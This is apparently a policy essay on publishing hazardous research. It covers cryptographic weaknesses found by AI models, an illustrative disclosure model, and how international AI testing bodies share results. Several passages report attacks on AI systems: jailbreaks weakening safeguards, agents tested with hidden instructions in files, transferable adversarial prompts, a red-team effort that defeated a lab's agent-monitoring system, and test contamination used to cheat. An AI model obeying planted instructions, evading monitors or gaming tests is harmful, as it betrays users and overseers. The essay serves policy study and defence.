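Publication helps attackers little if they would have discovered the same thing themselves or heard it from other attackers. It also helps them little if they cannot use it, because they lack the skill or because the paper covers only the first step of an expensive project. The attackers who gain most can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Which attackers these are depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight helps expert groups that had nearly reached it, while finished code helps people who could not have written it.

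Publishing a danger helps defenders only if they did not already know about it and can use the information. How much it helps depends on how many more people start working on a fix, whether a good fix is possible, and how easily the fix can reach everyone who needs it.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject an argument researchers sometimes make, that publishing is harmless because another group will soon publish the same result. They want researchers to consider what they would want the whole field to do, because otherwise each group can use the next one to justify publishing. Governments in an international body could follow this advice more easily than a single laboratory could, because they could adopt one rule together, although laboratories in other countries could still ignore it.

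### Why software flaws are a favourable case

A programmer can often patch a software flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Software flaws are also plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries, so an attacker has a fair chance of finding one without help.

In coordinated disclosure, the delay before publication lets the software's maker check the report and prepare a patch, and the agreed date gives it a reason to hurry. Publication then shows users why they should update and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake. It also shows attackers where to look, so anyone slow to update is in more danger than before.

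Physical locks are much harder to fix than software. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a large building could work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, door by door. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but publishing such flaws was normal in his field.

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some dangers have no adequate defence. HIV still had no vaccine when they wrote, despite decades of research. A uranium centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb but does not help its neighbour build a better shelter. The dispute over the bird flu papers was partly about this, because the dissenters on the US advisory board doubted that health agencies could act on the results.

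### Why AI research may favour attackers

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security, a field its critics also drew on. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that withholding it was futile.

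Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides relied too heavily on the comparison with software. The students had shown that some people could copy GPT-2, but many potential attackers had less skill and computing power. Even fewer people outside the field could have come up with the original idea.

AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. Criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. This worked because people trust a familiar voice, and that habit is too useful to give up. Detection software is only a partial answer, because attackers can train their systems to evade a detector they have access to. Screening calls for fake voices would also mean monitoring everyone's calls, and would sometimes flag real people.

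Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases". They reasoned from examples without counting cases, so their conclusion is a reason for caution but doesn't measure how often publishing makes misuse worse. Their examples also predate AI models that can find flaws in software and mathematics. Digital flaws are the easiest kind to repair, but repairs may now take longer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that AI models find so many software bugs that the people who sort, confirm and fix them struggle to keep up.

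Whether a weakness in an AI model can be repaired for every user depends on where the model runs. The developer can repair a faulty safeguard for everyone at once if the model runs only on its servers, but nobody can make people who have downloaded the model install the repair.

### A small model of the decision

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, and does not estimate the danger of any real weakness. It measures harm as a share of the full loss, meaning the damage that attackers would do if they knew of the weakness and no defender had prepared. It uses four quantities:

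- r is the chance that attackers find the weakness unaided.
- m is the share of the full loss that remains if everyone is told.
- m′ is the share that remains if only selected defenders are told.
- q is the chance that those defenders leak the weakness to attackers.

If the finder withholds the result, nobody prepares, and attackers cause the full loss with probability r. If the finder publishes it, attackers certainly know, but defenders' preparations reduce the loss to m. If the finder tells only a few defenders, attackers may still discover the weakness themselves, or may learn of it from a leak. The expected losses are therefore:

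- Withhold: r
- Publish: m
- Share with a few: (r + (1 − r)q)m′

Suppose that r = 0.4, m = 0.3, m′ = 0.5 and q = 0.2. Withholding gives an expected loss of 0.40 and publishing gives 0.30. With limited sharing, the chance that attackers learn of the weakness is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.52, and half of the full loss remains, so the expected loss is 0.26 and limited sharing is the best choice. If q rises to 0.6, the expected loss from limited sharing becomes 0.38 and publishing becomes the best choice. Limited sharing and publishing have the same expected loss when q is one third.

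The best choice also depends on how likely attackers are to succeed alone. The table keeps the other numbers as they were at first, with q at 0.2:

| Chance that attackers find it unaided | Withhold | Publish | Share with a few |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.10** | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | **0.26** |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | **0.30** | 0.42 |

Publication is best if attackers will almost certainly find the weakness anyway, but secrecy is best if they are unlikely to find it. If defenders can do nothing about the weakness, so that m and m′ are both close to 1, telling anyone only adds to the risk.

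The model omits scientific value, accountability and fair access. Publishing a weakness may help other researchers design something stronger, and it lets outsiders check whether the people responsible have fixed it. An m′ of 0.5 doesn't show whether access is fair, because it could mean that everyone is half protected or that half the world is safe and the other half is completely exposed.

The model also leaves out time. Defences improve after a warning, so a finder can tell a few people first and publish once most of them are safe, as in coordinated disclosure. The model also assumes that nobody can steal a withheld result. In practice, r and q are the hardest numbers to estimate, because attackers who find a weakness and people who leak one usually keep quiet about it.

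### The attacks that Anthropic published in July

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. One was on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is authentic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards, was considering HAWK because it was meant to withstand quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break most signature schemes now in use, but nobody has built one.

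HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The AI model found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work needed to recover a secret key for a small version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but the designers would have to double the key size to restore the intended security, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

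The other attack was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for data that two parties encrypt with a shared key. The standard version that Anthropic studied scrambles the data in 10 rounds, and the attack works on only 7. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, but it put no real system at risk, since the attacker would also have to get the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, a number with 32 digits.

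In June, Anthropic told HAWK's authors about the flaw in their design. It consulted academics to confirm the findings, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and sent a notice to NIST's public mailing list when it released the results. It published both papers in full, along with code that demonstrates the HAWK attack and a record of the model's reasoning about AES. With academics from three universities, it released a set of tests of how well AI models can break ciphers.

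Publishing these results was easy to justify because attackers could do almost no direct damage with them. Nobody relied on HAWK, and nobody could carry out the attack on AES. Publication let NIST consider the flaw in HAWK before choosing a standard, and it let cryptographers check the work. They had good reason to, since the model found the AES attack in a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct. The release did carry what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because anyone with a comparable model learned that it could find such attacks and roughly how much that would cost.

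Anthropic wrote that researchers should consider how to respond if a harder case arose, in which an AI model found a weakness that attackers could use immediately against real systems.

### The weaknesses withheld in December

On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies announced that American AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They named no company (Robinson 2026, *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed*). One of the three was the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government communications. It urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

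Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had promptly reported them to the US government and restricted access to them, and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found them. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

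Neither company named the affected methods. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Web traffic, online banking and card payments depend on these two families of methods.

The December weaknesses resemble the flaw in master-key locks more than an ordinary software bug. No single company can repair them, because the owners of countless systems must each replace their cryptography. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details and are hurrying, do not expect to finish replacing theirs until the first half of 2027. New cryptography also cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored. If the companies had published a usable attack in December, much of the danger would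 have lasted for years.

Most defenders also do not need to know the method, since a bank replaces RSA in the same way however the attack works. The government and the companies issued a warning without the method, which gave defenders most of what they needed and gave attackers much less. In the illustrative model, a warning might prompt attackers to search harder, raising r from 0.4 to 0.5, but lead enough people to upgrade that only 0.4 of the full loss remains. The expected loss would then be 0.20, lower than for any of the three original options. If the warning raised r to 0.8 instead, the expected loss would be 0.32 and full publication would be slightly better.

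A vague warning can also do harm. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, which uses elliptic curves, lost more than 20% of its value amid the alarm. Owners with many systems to replace would also like to know which are in most danger. Independent cryptographers cannot confirm that the new standards lack the same weaknesses, so they have to trust the companies and the government.

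Secrecy will probably keep the methods from others for months rather than many years. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, so others with similar models could do the same, although the companies did not say whether they had found the same ones. Wheatley reports that some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the leading American ones, but such estimates describe general ability and may not apply to breaking codes. Withholding the methods for now seems justified, because publication would help attackers long before most defenders could finish upgrading. The case for withholding them will weaken as more systems are upgraded. Coordinated disclosure ordinarily makes the details public eventually, but neither company set a date or condition for releasing its methods.

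### The reported request for a pause

The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had gone further and asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that only a small team coordinating closely with the agency would do any further work. Wheatley cites reports that Anthropic stopped in October and that OpenAI and Google followed in November, but VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. The joint statement did not mention a pause.

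Wheatley writes that Reuters then reported that the NSA was considering permanent controls. Under these controls, researchers at AI companies would need a US security clearance to work on cryptography, the agency would see any new code-breaking discovery first, and commercial models would be less able to find weaknesses. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

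A pause in research would remove the risk of new discoveries being stolen, which withholding results cannot do. VandeHei reported that US intelligence officials feared China might take the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A pause would also give defenders more time to upgrade before American researchers discovered anything worse.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, objected to slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomed cooperation with security agencies and accepted that researchers should be careful when disclosing weaknesses in systems already in use. But she argued that nobody could confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, and that people trust cryptography because researchers have spent decades trying to break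 it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but many experts without that interest make the same argument.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Other experts thought a clearance rule would be unworkable because the companies employ researchers from many countries, and some might lose access to their own work. Geller (2026) found in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that both large companies and independent experts believed the controls would harm national security.

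The value of a pause depends largely on whether foreign laboratories need American results. If they could find the same weaknesses alone within a few months, defenders would lose their early warning and gain little. A pause would be worth much more if stolen work would save those laboratories years. Nobody outside the agencies and companies has good evidence on this. A pause would also come at a bad time for testing the post-quantum standards, since governments and companies are about to rely on them. Days before the warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematics used in post-quantum encryption. Goldwasser judged that the attack would need impossibly large resources to threaten today's systems, but wanted scientists to study it.

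Some testing would continue in secret. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the NSA has spent months using AI to check cryptographic standards without releasing the results. But the NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so it can benefit from a weakness that nobody repairs. Soghoian said outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge. In this case the agency urged people to abandon the vulnerable methods, which is some evidence that it put defence first.

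### The review of cryptography papers around 1980

The NSA had tried to restrain cryptography research before. In the late 1970s, university researchers began to publish powerful new methods, including RSA. The agency worried that other countries would adopt codes it could not break, or would learn how to break American ones. After a public row over government secrecy orders on two inventors' patent applications, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, called for talks with academics.

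In 1981, a study group set up by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, which authors were free to refuse. George Davida, a computer scientist who had received one of the secrecy orders, was the only member to dissent. Some researchers submitted papers, but the review never became a normal part of publishing in the field. Open research went on to produce much of the cryptography that now protects the internet, a benefit that nobody could have measured in 1981. In the early 1990s, the US government also tried and failed to restrict the export and use of strong encryption.

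Voluntary restraint might work better today, because only a few companies have AI models that can make such discoveries. AI companies also can't refuse a government request as easily as an academic could refuse the NSA's in 1981. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration has rejected or held back several unreleased models. A company that wants to release its next model therefore has a strong reason to cooperate.

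### Countries that rely on the same cryptography

People worldwide use RSA and elliptic curves, but the companies reported the weaknesses to one government. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. The prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment and called the danger neither imminent nor pervasive, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

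Britain's NCSC told organisations to act urgently but to follow its existing timetable, under which the most important systems must change over to post-quantum protection by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already had this protection. The American call to accelerate immediately applied to the most sensitive government networks, so it may be consistent with the British position. A company or government that has not seen the evidence cannot tell whether 2030 is soon enough.

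*The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that officials and researchers in Europe were uneasy about relying on American intelligence agencies to judge the security of their own systems. Governments without access to classified briefings must decide how much to spend on new cryptography based on little more than a public warning. Cryptographers from several countries could examine the discoveries together and say publicly which systems to replace first, without releasing the methods. This would increase the risk of a leak, but other governments would no longer have to rely on the judgment of an agency that also spies on some of them.

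## What do international AI safety bodies share today?

Governments share advice on testing AI models, along with the overall results of some tests, but they have no common channel for findings too dangerous to publish. No single intergovernmental AI safety body exists. The Network comes closest, and two panels of experts summarise research for governments but do no testing. The most sensitive findings go to a few governments that already trust each other, as when the United States told Britain about the weaknesses in cryptography.

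### The Network and its change of name

The Network began in November 2024 with a meeting in San Francisco, announced in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most take part through a national institute that tests AI models. China is not a member, although it has some of the world's leading AI developers.

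In December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing, which the government hoped would build public trust and encourage people to use AI.

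The American government, which takes part through NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has further aims. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI wanted testing practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

The narrower focus probably makes cooperation easier, since governments that disagree about which AI risks matter most can still agree on how to score a test. It also gives the Network less reason to handle other results, such as incident reports.

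### The first joint test, November 2024

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. They used public question sets, and their specialists met every week. They wanted to learn how to test together, so they accepted questions too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

Institutes in Singapore, Britain and America tested the same model on a set of school mathematics problems. It first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The three institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software picked out the model's answers in different ways and set different limits on the length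 of its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The teams' scores differed more on a reading test, and faulty code was not the cause. The American team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the British team at 73.3. The Americans had spent more time refining their instructions to the model and had asked it to reason step by step.

A government that received only one of these scores could easily have misjudged the model. If the test had measured a dangerous skill, a nine-point gap might have affected a decision about the model's release. The institutes could explain the differences only because they showed each other their working. The public report includes the scores and the explanation, but not the code or logs.

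### Ten languages, February 2025

The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore and Japan led this part, and members translated more than 6,000 prompts. The prompts covered ten languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili, and five kinds of harm, such as violent crime and breaches of privacy. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

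*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models tested gave acceptable answers 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. The automated grader was unreliable in some languages and disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information.

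The exercise also showed why a result can be hard to use in another country. One prompt concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that copyright in Eliot's work had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer described a violation there. A foreign government needs to know whose law the reviewers applied before it can interpret their scores.

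Britain led a separate test of hacking skills, using a public set of tasks and an internal one that France had developed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives the number of attempts (130,000 for the French set alone) but not how many succeeded. The network shared more from the language tests. Singapore's institute put the prompts online, and the report names the two models as Mistral Large and Gemma 2, without identifying which scored higher.

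### AI agents, July 2025

The third exercise tested AI agents, models that can use tools and carry out a task in several steps. The Network published it to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). All ten members except the United States took part.

Singapore led tests of AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as obtaining another person's chat history. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group was vague or less obviously risky. For example, a file of posts to publish might include a password. The tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage.

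Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the two agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. The best rates in the earlier language exercise were around 99%. These figures suggest that safeguards built for conversation work less well when a model can act, but they exaggerate the danger because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or by being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks went wrong because the agent could not carry them out. The models and the risks also differed between the two exercises.

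Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two more models on hacking tasks. They varied settings such as the number of attempts and the amount of text a model could produce. Doubling the text limit led to almost no extra successes, though a more capable model might have made better use of it. Faults in the test environment affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have understated their abilities. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, calls this the largest test members had run together, and it appears to be the latest they have published.

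The Network named none of the models in this exercise. In the first exercise, it had named the model and published its scores, and in the second it had named the models without saying which scores belonged to which. Members had a reasonable argument for withholding the names, because they were studying test methods and scores from small samples could have been unfair to a developer. But a hospital or ministry cannot use the results to choose a model, and outside researchers cannot repeat the tests on the same models.

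### Tests before release

Most of the models used in the joint exercises were already public. Governments learn more from testing a model before its release, when the developer can still change it, but only two members have published such joint tests. In 2024 the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1, released that December, and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST reported that they gave each developer their findings before the model was released.

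The US and UK AI Safety Institutes ran separate tests of the same model that were meant to complement each other, covering biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. They published only the American results for biology, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). So even these close partners published different amounts. The published accounts do not indicate whether the Network's other eight members saw the British findings.

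### What the Network asks evaluators to report

In February 2026 the Network published a list of practices its members agreed on. The members wanted evaluators to explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the test. They also wanted evaluators to describe each test separately, estimate the uncertainty in the results, and present the main findings so that a policymaker without technical training can follow them.

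Members did not agree on what evaluators should withhold. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this as an open question because a full description of a method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. Members thought the problem was less serious for harmless skills, such as those that public question sets measure. They also disagreed on how closely evaluators should have to follow a standard report template.

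The Network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* contains detailed advice on keeping records. Evaluators should:

- keep full logs of what the model received and produced, and of how any automated grader judged it;
- record the exact version of the model, the company that ran it, the code and all the settings;
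- note each change they made to the test, why they made it and what effect it had;
- record whether the model's safeguards were on, and describe any methods they used to get around them.

These records would have spared the three institutes much of their investigation in 2024, but the guidance barely covers who should see the logs. The last item is the hardest to share, because those descriptions would also help an attacker. The Network does advise that keeping test questions or answers private lowers the risk of a model training on them.

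The guidance covers only tests that others have already designed and that software can grade. It leaves out deliberate attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they could not otherwise do. These tests are the most likely to produce results that someone could misuse. Members also published papers on the questions left open in February. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions one in which Canada's institute set out what evaluators should withhold, but the other members have not adopted this as a rule. The Network plans to deal with AI agents next.

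### Two panels that summarise research

The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI both collect evidence for governments. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to produce an annual assessment based on existing research. Its 40 members serve as individuals and do not represent their countries.

Neither is designed to receive confidential material, because their authority depends on readers being able to check the evidence. An expert who also advises a government may know about unpublished findings but could not cite them. This limits what both groups can tell governments about the newest models, since developers and national institutes hold much of the information about them. But any country can read their work, even one without its own institute.

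A panel could in principle have a few members with security clearance read confidential findings and state publicly whether the findings support the panel's conclusions. Readers would have to trust those members, as the public had to trust the NSABB about its classified briefing on bird flu, and governments would have to agree on who gets clearance.

### The Paris Call and the Barbados summit

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of political leaders, AI executives and researchers that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

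Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, gave a different list of signatories from the Dutch one. It had six countries, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, and ten companies, adding Sakana AI of Japan. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Even on the Dutch list, which has more countries, only four of the Network's ten members signed.

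The signatories made a more definite promise about publication than the Network has. They agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could include test tools, risk assessments and procedures for deliberately attacking models. They also thought the Network could help make results easier to compare. But the declaration does not define "non-sensitive" or name anyone to decide what qualifies, so a company could classify an embarrassing result as sensitive, and a careless government could publish something dangerous.

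The developers agreed to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories called rapid warning systems essential and supported faster sharing of information about serious cyber incidents and cases in which people lose control of an AI system. However, they committed only to exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help and what it should cover.

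CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the declaration as weak. The text supports that criticism, since it sets no deadline for the repository or the alerts and no common limit on risk. The signatories also haven't announced anything like the grant conditions that made the Bermuda Principles binding. The first sign that they intend to keep their promise will be findings published in the agreed format.

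Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks. Al Jazeera (2026), in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, reported that he wanted independent oversight to back it. Unlike the Paris Call, his request set a deadline, but governments are free to ignore it. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade them to meet it.

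### Secrecy about American model testing

The United States matters more than any other member because American companies develop most of the leading models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. As of early November, the administration would not disclose information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

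Other governments cannot tell from public sources what the Americans test for or what result would delay a release. They also do not know whether they would hear about a serious danger before a model reached their citizens.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Test questions lose their value once published, and companies would be less willing to hand over unreleased models if their trade secrets might leak. These reasons apply much more to a test's contents than to the rules for running it. The government could publish its criteria, the number of models it has examined and the kinds of risk it considers without helping an attacker. CAISI has already published draft guidance on automated testing, so American officials accept that at least some methods can be public.

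### Which results have a route between governments

The table shows how each kind of result now reaches other governments. It covers only publicly known arrangements, and intelligence agencies may exchange more.

| Kind of result | Current route | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on test methods | Public documents from the Network | Omits attacks on safeguards and tests of AI agents |
| Test questions | Many are public; France's hacking tasks went to partners | No common rule on which to keep private |
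| Average scores | Public reports on joint tests | Often no way to tell which model got which score |
| Code and full logs | Exchanged by institutes working on the same test | No shared repository yet |
| Findings on unreleased models | Joint American and British tests in 2024, with results given to the developer | No known route to the other eight members |
| Warnings about weaknesses in systems already in use | Classified channels between allies | Most countries get only a public warning |
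| Incident reports | No common international route | The Paris signatories have promised only to explore one |
| Records of successful attacks on safeguards | No common international route | No agreement on who may receive them |
| Models retrained to test how dangerous they could become | No common international route | No agreement on who may hold a copy |

Sharing the material in the first four rows mostly takes effort and money, because it is largely harmless and the institutes have already shown they can exchange it. Sharing the material in the last five requires governments to trust each other with something that could cause harm or embarrass a company. A country such as Kenya, which is outside the small group of close allies, can help write and grade the tests and still have no assured way of hearing about the most serious results.

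## Which AI safety results should be open to everyone?

Most AI safety results would help an attacker very little, so researchers can publish them. The clearest exceptions are question-and-answer sets about weapons, working methods for defeating a model's safeguards, and models retrained to be dangerous. Publication can also do harm without helping attackers. A test may stop measuring anything useful once it is public, and a new safety method may help a competitor build a more powerful model.

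### Canada's guidance for evaluators

In February 2026 the Network's members could not agree on what evaluators should withhold. The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposed an answer later that year in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on the website of Canada's industry ministry. The institute's default is to "maximize transparency". It asks evaluators to publish at least:

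- what they wanted to find out, and in which settings the result applies;
- what they measured and how;
- which model or system they tested, with its settings;
- the limits of the result, including its statistical uncertainty;
- any conflict of interest, such as a tie to the developer.

The institute names three kinds of material to withhold and suggests what to publish in place of each:

- Datasets with safety-critical content, such as detailed questions and answers about making weapons or attacking computer networks. Evaluators should publish how they built and checked the dataset, a general description of it, and possibly some invented examples.
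- Insights from deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards. The public should get a high-level description of the data and set-up from which nobody could work out the attacks.
- Test sets that developers might use as training data. Evaluators should publish part of the set and keep the rest back.

The amount of detail to share depends on the audience. The public needs enough to understand a result, and trusted bodies such as governments can see more under controls. Developers may need everything, including the weaknesses, so they can fix their models.

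The guidance is sensible but leaves the hardest decisions to the evaluator, who must judge what a reader could infer from a description. It also covers only evaluations, so training methods, research on how models work, trained models, incident reports and measurements of research speed need separate answers.

### Evaluation methods and statistics

When American, British and Singaporean institutes got different scores from the same model in 2024, they found the causes only by comparing their methods. Publishing methods lets everyone else make such comparisons. Statistics are just as important. Suppose model A answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 87. ISED calculates that A's 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect from repeating the test with similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. The same calculation for B gives about 79% to 92%. The ranges overlap so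 much that the test is a poor reason to prefer B.

Confidence intervals don't help an attacker. A full account of the method is riskier if the test measured a dangerous skill, as the Network's members recognised. The evidence for this risk comes mostly from reasoning rather than recorded cases, but an evaluator can easily reduce it by leaving out the instructions and tools that raised the score. Everything else about methods and statistics should be public.

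### Questions about weapons and cyberattacks

If a set of weapons questions were public, any laboratory could use it to check a developer's claim that its model is safe. The fear is that the answers would serve as a manual. That risk depends on what is published, since questions alone reveal less than correct, expert-checked answers. A reader would also need materials and skill to use the answers, as with the bird flu papers.

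Researchers can sometimes publish a substitute for material that is too sensitive to share. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released *The WMDP Benchmark*, a set of more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, after removing sensitive material. Other teams could then measure whether a model had this background knowledge and try to remove it. But a model that answers these questions well may still be unable to help anyone build a weapon, so governments also need harder tests that they cannot publish.

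There is little direct evidence of harm, but the case for withholding the answers is strong. The possible damage is very large, and the public loses little as long as it still learns how the evaluators built the test and how models scored.

### How safeguards fail

Users need to know if a model's safeguards are weak, and developers can learn from each other's failures. For example, publishing the Network's finding that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English alerts both groups without giving attackers specific prompts to use. Publishing a working attack is riskier because attackers can use it directly, possibly against more than one model. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that attacks developed on openly available models also worked on several commercial ones. An evaluator who warns only one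 developer before publishing an attack may therefore put users of other developers' models at risk.

Two exercises by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, show how to publish this kind of result. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week attempt to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and a similar exercise at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Both uncovered new vulnerabilities. METR's account of the OpenAI exercise, published on 22 October 2026, described the system as it stood up to 21 July, three months earlier. A related item in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its working systems, but that METR had not verified this.

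General findings about safeguards should be open to everyone. Researchers should report working attacks first to every developer whose models are affected. They can publish the details after the flaw is fixed, except where many people run downloaded copies of the model.

### Why published test sets lose their value

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of internet text. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model can score well by reproducing what it has seen, and the score no longer predicts how it will handle new questions. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen by accident or as a way of cheating.

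In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for contamination by writing more than a thousand new problems to match a popular public set in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although the leading models of the time showed little loss. Contamination is therefore real, but its size varies between models, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct for it.

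Some evaluators put a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters, into their published files. Developers can use it to filter the files out of their training data, and a model that can reproduce the string has probably been trained on them. This works only if developers cooperate and websites that copy the questions also copy the string.

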